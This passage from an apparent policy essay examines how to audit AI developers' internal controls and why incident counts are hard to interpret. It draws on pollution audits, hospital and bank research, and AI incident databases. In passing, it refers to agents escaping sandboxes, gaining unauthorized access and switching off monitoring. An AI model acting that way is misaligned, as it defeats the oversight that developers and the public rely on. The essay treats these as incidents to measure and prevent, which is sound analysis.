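Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the accord by legally requiring outside audits, so a developer can't choose to stop them. But audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, where a plant that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity. Around 30 percent of the plants in the study still submitted no report in a given year, sometimes because they claimed to be exempt, and many of the submitted reports were false. A law requiring audits therefore also needs rules on who chooses the auditor and who checks the auditor's work.

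AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also accept complaints about their conduct. This would make it easier to identify bad auditors, but it resembles the certification Gujarat already had.

SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defense in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit, but just as strong a reason to choose the most lenient approved body. The state could have discouraged this by repeating some of each body's tests and withdrawing approval from those that missed serious problems. Without such checks, SB 813 could have done more harm than the accord, because an unreliable certificate would have made it harder for victims to win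 compensation.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could see problems that a yearly audit would miss. METR's investigators reached OpenAI only after the Hugging Face breach, but an embedded evaluator could have asked in May about the agents' message board.

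If a developer pays its evaluators and can end their contracts, they have much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors under the old rules, even if they work inside the company and can see every internal message. It would be safer to pay them from a common fund and require an outside body's agreement before a developer can remove them. The right to publish is also important because neither company's promise gives an authority the power to act on the evaluators' findings. The developer could still remove details that would help an attacker, as OpenAI could in METR's report, but the evaluators should be free to say when a deletion changes their conclusions.

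Close contact may also affect auditors' judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results show that better incentives can overcome some of this bias, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Staying impartial is much harder for an evaluator who has lunch with the safety team every day. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, although each new one would have to learn the company's systems.

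### Secrecy, security and the shortage of auditors

Developers have reasonable objections to copying the Gujarat reform. An AI auditor may see training methods that a competitor would pay for, or a list of unfixed weaknesses that an attacker could use, whereas an auditor who learns everything about a textile plant can't do much damage with the information. Random assignment would also force a developer to give access to auditors it hadn't chosen, some of whom might have worked for a rival the year before.

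These risks justify restrictions on auditors, but they don't require the developer to choose its own auditors. An outside body could check auditors' backgrounds and assign them from an approved list, and a developer could reject one for a specific reason, such as a recent job at a competitor. Auditors could do sensitive work in a clean room, and the second team could repeat the tests there.

The shortage of qualified people, whom the developers also want to hire, is harder to solve. Having a second team repeat only a sample of the tests would at least limit the number of additional auditors needed. If the first auditors ran 100 tests at each of six developers, a second team that repeated 20 percent of them would run 120 tests.

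Better pay would also help. The Gujarat scheme paid well above the usual price, and in both years more auditors volunteered than it could use. But those auditors were already certified, so the scheme only had to attract existing specialists. Training AI auditors would take longer. In the meantime, the few good ones could begin with controls that are easy to test twice, such as network isolation and access to model weights.

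## Why is it hard to show that a control regime reduces incidents?

In Gujarat, researchers could check the new audit rules because a second team measured the pollution. Nobody has a comparable measure of operational incidents at AI developers. Outsiders can only count the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a control regime can change that count without changing how often incidents occur.

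### A careful firm can look worse

Developers record only the incidents they detect, so a developer with fewer incidents can record more of them. Suppose a careful developer has 20 incidents in a year and detects 80 percent of them, while a careless one has 40 and detects 25 percent. The careful developer records 16 incidents and the careless one records 10. The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a new rule halves a developer's incidents from 40 to 20 but raises its detection rate from 40 to 80 percent, the developer records 16 incidents in both years and the rule appears to have had no effect.

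The number of recorded incidents can rise sharply because people report more of them. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, studied 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. Staff filed about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005, when the reporting system was new, and almost 1.1 million in a single year by 2013. Hospitals can't have become that much more dangerous, so most of the increase must have come from more reporting.

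Regulators had been using incident-reporting rates to compare hospitals' safety. Howell and colleagues found no relationship in 2011 between these rates and hospitals' death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Hospitals where more staff had seen an incident in the past month didn't report significantly more either. Reporting was somewhat higher where staff felt the hospital encouraged it, and lower where they felt the hospital punished people involved in incidents. These correlations are weak, and the death rate is a crude measure of safety. Howell and colleagues also state in their abstract that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but their tables don't clearly support this. Their main advice, not to judge a hospital's safety by its reporting rate, still seems right.

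A high number of incident reports isn't a sign of safety either. In *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, staff who had reported more than five events gave the highest ratings for openness and for how their hospital treated people who made mistakes, but those who had reported none gave the highest ratings for teamwork between units and for patient handovers. The frequent reporters may have worked in places that were more open and also had more going wrong.

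Press attention adds another bias. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. It also warns that databases built from news coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI has a huge number of users and may well have more incidents than most companies, but the ranking doesn't show how much of its count is due to press attention.

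Slow discovery of incidents makes a new control regime look better than it is. Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang, in *Business Complexity and Risk Management*, found that operational failures at American banks took about four years on average to be discovered and to end. They had data up to 2012 but used only failures that began by the end of 2005, because many later ones were probably still undiscovered. A regulator that compared the year before a new rule with the year after would probably see an improvement even if the rule did nothing.

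### Eight incidents, then four

Suppose a developer detects every incident and has 8 in the year before a new rule and 4 in the year after. If the rule had no effect and nothing else changed, each of the 12 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year. The probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, is then the probability that 12 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 4.

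Twelve tosses can produce 2^12 = 4,096 different sequences. Of these, 495 have 8 heads, 220 have 9, 66 have 10, 12 have 11 and 1 has 12, for a total of 794. The probability of 8 or more heads is therefore 794 / 4,096 = 0.194. A split at least as uneven in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided probability, or p-value, is about 0.39. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

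| Incidents before | Incidents after | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.03 |

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from an 89 percent fall in the incident rate to an 87 percent rise, so the data provide almost no evidence on whether the rule worked, and the p-value of 0.39 doesn't show that it failed. Starting from 8 incidents, the developer would have to cut incidents to 1 or none for the fall to be statistically significant by the usual test.

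The last row has the same yearly rates as the first but covers four years before the rule and four years after it. That is enough data to make chance an unlikely explanation. But over eight years the developer's models, staff and products would also change, and any of those changes could explain the fall. Pooling four developers with the same figures could give 48 incidents in two years. If they all adopted the rule at once, though, anything else that changed across the industry that year could also be responsible.

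The calculation also treats incidents as independent, which they often aren't. One weakness in a shared service can let agents escape from several tests. If each fault causes two incidents, the 32 and 16 incidents come from 16 and 8 faults, and the p-value rises to 0.15.

### Growth changes the risk

A developer whose agents do three times as much work will probably have more incidents even if its controls are just as good. Research on banks suggests that dividing incidents by the amount of work isn't enough to correct for this, because fast growth can also raise the incident rate.

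*Haste Makes Waste*, by Frame, McLemore and Mihov, uses confidential Federal Reserve records of 376,443 losses at 38 large American banks between 2001 and 2018 to compare each bank with itself at different times. When a bank's annual asset growth was one standard deviation (about 17 percentage points) higher, its operational losses per dollar of assets in the next quarter were 23.8 percent higher, relative to the average.

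Managers who like risk may both expand quickly and neglect controls. To test this, Frame and colleagues looked at mergers, which make a bank grow suddenly. Losses per dollar of assets were higher in the year after a merger than in the year before it. They dated each loss by when the failure happened, so the increase doesn't come from old failures that the bank inherited and then discovered. Banks choose when to merge, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Fast-growing banks might also attract more supervisors, who then find more wrongdoing, but the link between growth and losses remained after the researchers allowed for the hours that Federal Reserve staff had spent on each bank.

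The link between banks' growth and their losses appeared mainly when a bank's workforce was growing fastest, which fits the idea that new staff make mistakes and managers can't keep up. It was weaker at banks with more independent directors. After 2010 there was no clear link. Growth and losses both varied less in those years, so an effect would have been harder to detect, but stricter regulation after the financial crisis may also have weakened the effect.

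Chernobai and colleagues studied banks' expansion into new kinds of business. Between 1996 and 1999, the United States loosened and then removed its limits on banks' securities and insurance activities. Banks that had already moved beyond ordinary banking were in the best position to use this freedom, so the researchers compared them with banks that hadn't. Between 1994–1996 and 2000–2002, the average annual number of publicly known operational failures per bank rose by 0.01 in the less diversified group. It rose by about 0.24 more in the diversified group, where total losses also grew about 65 percent more. The groups showed no such difference between 1991–1993 and 1994–1996, so an older trend is unlikely to explain the result.

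Most of the effect came from banks that owned investment banking subsidiaries, and these banks were much larger than the others. Even after the researchers tried to match 18 of them with banks of similar size, the 18 had median assets of $60 billion, compared with $14 billion for their matches. The data on failures also came from public sources, and reporters may have paid more attention to large banks as they became more complicated. Some evidence suggests the effect faded after 2002, perhaps because the banks learned to manage their new businesses.

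AI developers can grow far faster than these banks did. A developer that triples in size within a year grows by 200 percent, or about 12 standard deviations in Frame and colleagues' data, which is too extreme for their estimate to predict its losses reliably. Growth could still plausibly increase those losses, since the developer will have many new employees and controls that it built for a smaller company. It may also go from selling a chatbot to selling agents that operate customers' computers, a new kind of business with new ways to fail. A control regime introduced during that expansion could prevent many incidents even as the total number, and the number per hour of work, increased.

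Size also complicates the correction. In *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020) found that a bank with 1 percent more assets tends to have 1.2 percent higher operational losses, so a bank twice as large would have about 2.3 times the losses. But when Frame and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for growth, larger size sometimes went with lower losses per dollar. A fair comparison therefore needs developers of similar size that are growing at similar speeds, and there may not be enough of them.

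### A few events cause most of the harm

*Operational Risk is More Systemic than You Think* (Berger, Curti and colleagues, 2020) examines 290,872 losses at 26 large American banks from 2002 to 2016. The largest 1 percent of losses, measured relative to each bank's assets, made up about 85 percent of the money lost in an average quarter. When losses are this concentrated, comparing two control regimes by the number of events could give a completely different result from comparing them by the harm.

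| What the regime prevents | Fall in number of events | Fall in losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the ordinary events | 49.5 percent | 7.5 percent |
| Half of the largest 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 42.5 percent |

A regulator that looked only at the number of incidents would choose the first regime. But the second regime's effect would be almost impossible to detect from a developer's record. A company with ten incidents a year would expect one from the most severe 1 percent about once a decade, so several years without a disaster are normal with or without good controls.

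The largest losses can also affect other firms. Berger and colleagues used share prices and accounts to measure how much each bank contributed to the risk of the whole financial system, including by estimating how much extra capital it would need in a crisis. A loss in the top 1 percent went with an increase of about two standard deviations in a bank's contribution, while smaller losses had no clear effect. They suggest that investors start to suspect similar hidden problems at comparable banks, and that the bank's trading partners may lose money. Some competitors may gain customers, but probably not enough to offset this. Because the measures depend on share prices, they reflect investors' fears as well as actual damage.

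Failures could spread more directly between AI developers because they share contractors and software. A study that compares a developer under a new regime with its competitors would miss some of this harm, or even count it as evidence that the competitors had worse controls.

We can learn about large incidents from small ones only if they have the same causes. There is some evidence that they do at banks, where faster growth raised losses overall and made the largest losses 6 to 9 percent more frequent. But the theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service may have little in common with the mistakes behind most near misses.

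### What public databases record

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists three commonly used collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. Each defines an incident differently. AIAAIC's definition requires that the event "becomes public", so it excludes failures that developers keep secret.

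The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The two counts aren't comparable, so the higher figure doesn't show that incidents suddenly multiplied. The OECD's monitor tracks media reports and includes hazards as well as incidents, as *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) explains. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, nearly all from English-language coverage. The database's totals for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported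 artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

Even the entries in one database may not be comparable. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 2 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, and 12 for 2025, in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. But some of the 2025 entries covered large numbers of conversations, so the estimated number of cases rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. The size of the increase therefore depends on whether one counts entries or estimated cases.

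For operational risk, the biggest gap in public incident databases is technical detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. Without these, an outsider often can't tell whether a sandbox, an access rule or a monitor failed. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), the databases also miss slow harms, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, that never produce a newsworthy event.

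Most entries in AI incident databases have little to do with frontier developers' internal controls. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla was the most frequently named deployer in the data it examined, with 39 incidents to OpenAI's 20. It also found that some entries might not count as AI incidents under a different definition, and it recommends regular audits of the databases. They are useful for learning how AI systems fail and give a minimum number of known cases, but they can't show whether a control regime works.

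### A measure that could work

A usable measure would start with a common definition. Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking every monitoring question in the same form: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count, and over what period. For agents at a developer, the question might be how many times per quarter an agent gets access that nobody authorized, for every million hours that agents run with access to tools. The definition would also need a rule for what counts as one incident. One option is to count everything that follows from a single fault as one incident and record separately how many runs and outside organizations it affected.

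Near misses should be counted along with harmful events because the larger count makes a real reduction easier to distinguish from chance. If there are nine near misses for every harmful event, then when harmful events fall from 8 to 4, near misses fall from 72 to 36. Chance would produce a difference as large as the one in near misses less than once in 100 comparisons, if the near misses are independent. But near misses and harmful events also need separate totals, because a better monitor turns harmful events into near misses by stopping more agents before they do damage. The combined total shows how often the sandbox failed, while the proportion that were harmful shows how often the monitor then failed to stop the agent in time.

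The denominator of the incident rate could be agent-hours, so 1,000 agents that each run for two hours would count as 2,000. This adjusts for growth in use, though not for the extra risk that fast growth may bring. Developers should report hacking tests, training, internal coding and customer use separately. Otherwise a company could lower its rate by running many agents on harmless work. A newer model may also take many more actions per hour than an older one, so developers should publish the number of actions too.

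Outside reviewers also have to check how many incidents are missing from the developer's list. They could search the raw logs of a random sample of runs and count how many of the incidents they find are on the list. In this invented example, they find 20 incidents in each year's sample.

| | Year before the rule | Year after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents on the developer's list | 24 | 36 |
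| Reviewers' incidents that are on the list | 8 of 20 (40 percent) | 16 of 20 (80 percent) |
| Estimated total (list ÷ share found) | 60 | 45 |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 15 million |
| Estimated incidents per million agent-hours | 6 | 3 |

The developer's own count rose by half even though the estimated rate fell by half. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals when reporting biases stay the same. Trends are therefore useful for routine monitoring, but a new control regime will often change how many of its incidents a company finds, so the reviewers would have to repeat their check each year.

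The estimates are still rough because each sample has only 20 incidents. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 12.6 before the rule and from 2.5 to 4.3 after it, and allowing for chance in the incidents themselves would widen both ranges. Searching more of the logs would narrow the ranges but would still miss incidents that left no trace, which is a real possibility when agents have switched off monitoring. Reviewers could plant some failures to see whether the logs capture them.

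Developers should date each incident by when it happened and update old totals as they discover more. They could then compare years fairly by using each year's total after the same delay, such as 12 months after the year ended. They should also investigate the most serious events individually and record any contractor, software or method involved that other developers also use. Legal reporting duties mainly cover severe harm, so they would provide some of the material for these investigations but almost no data on near misses or agent-hours.
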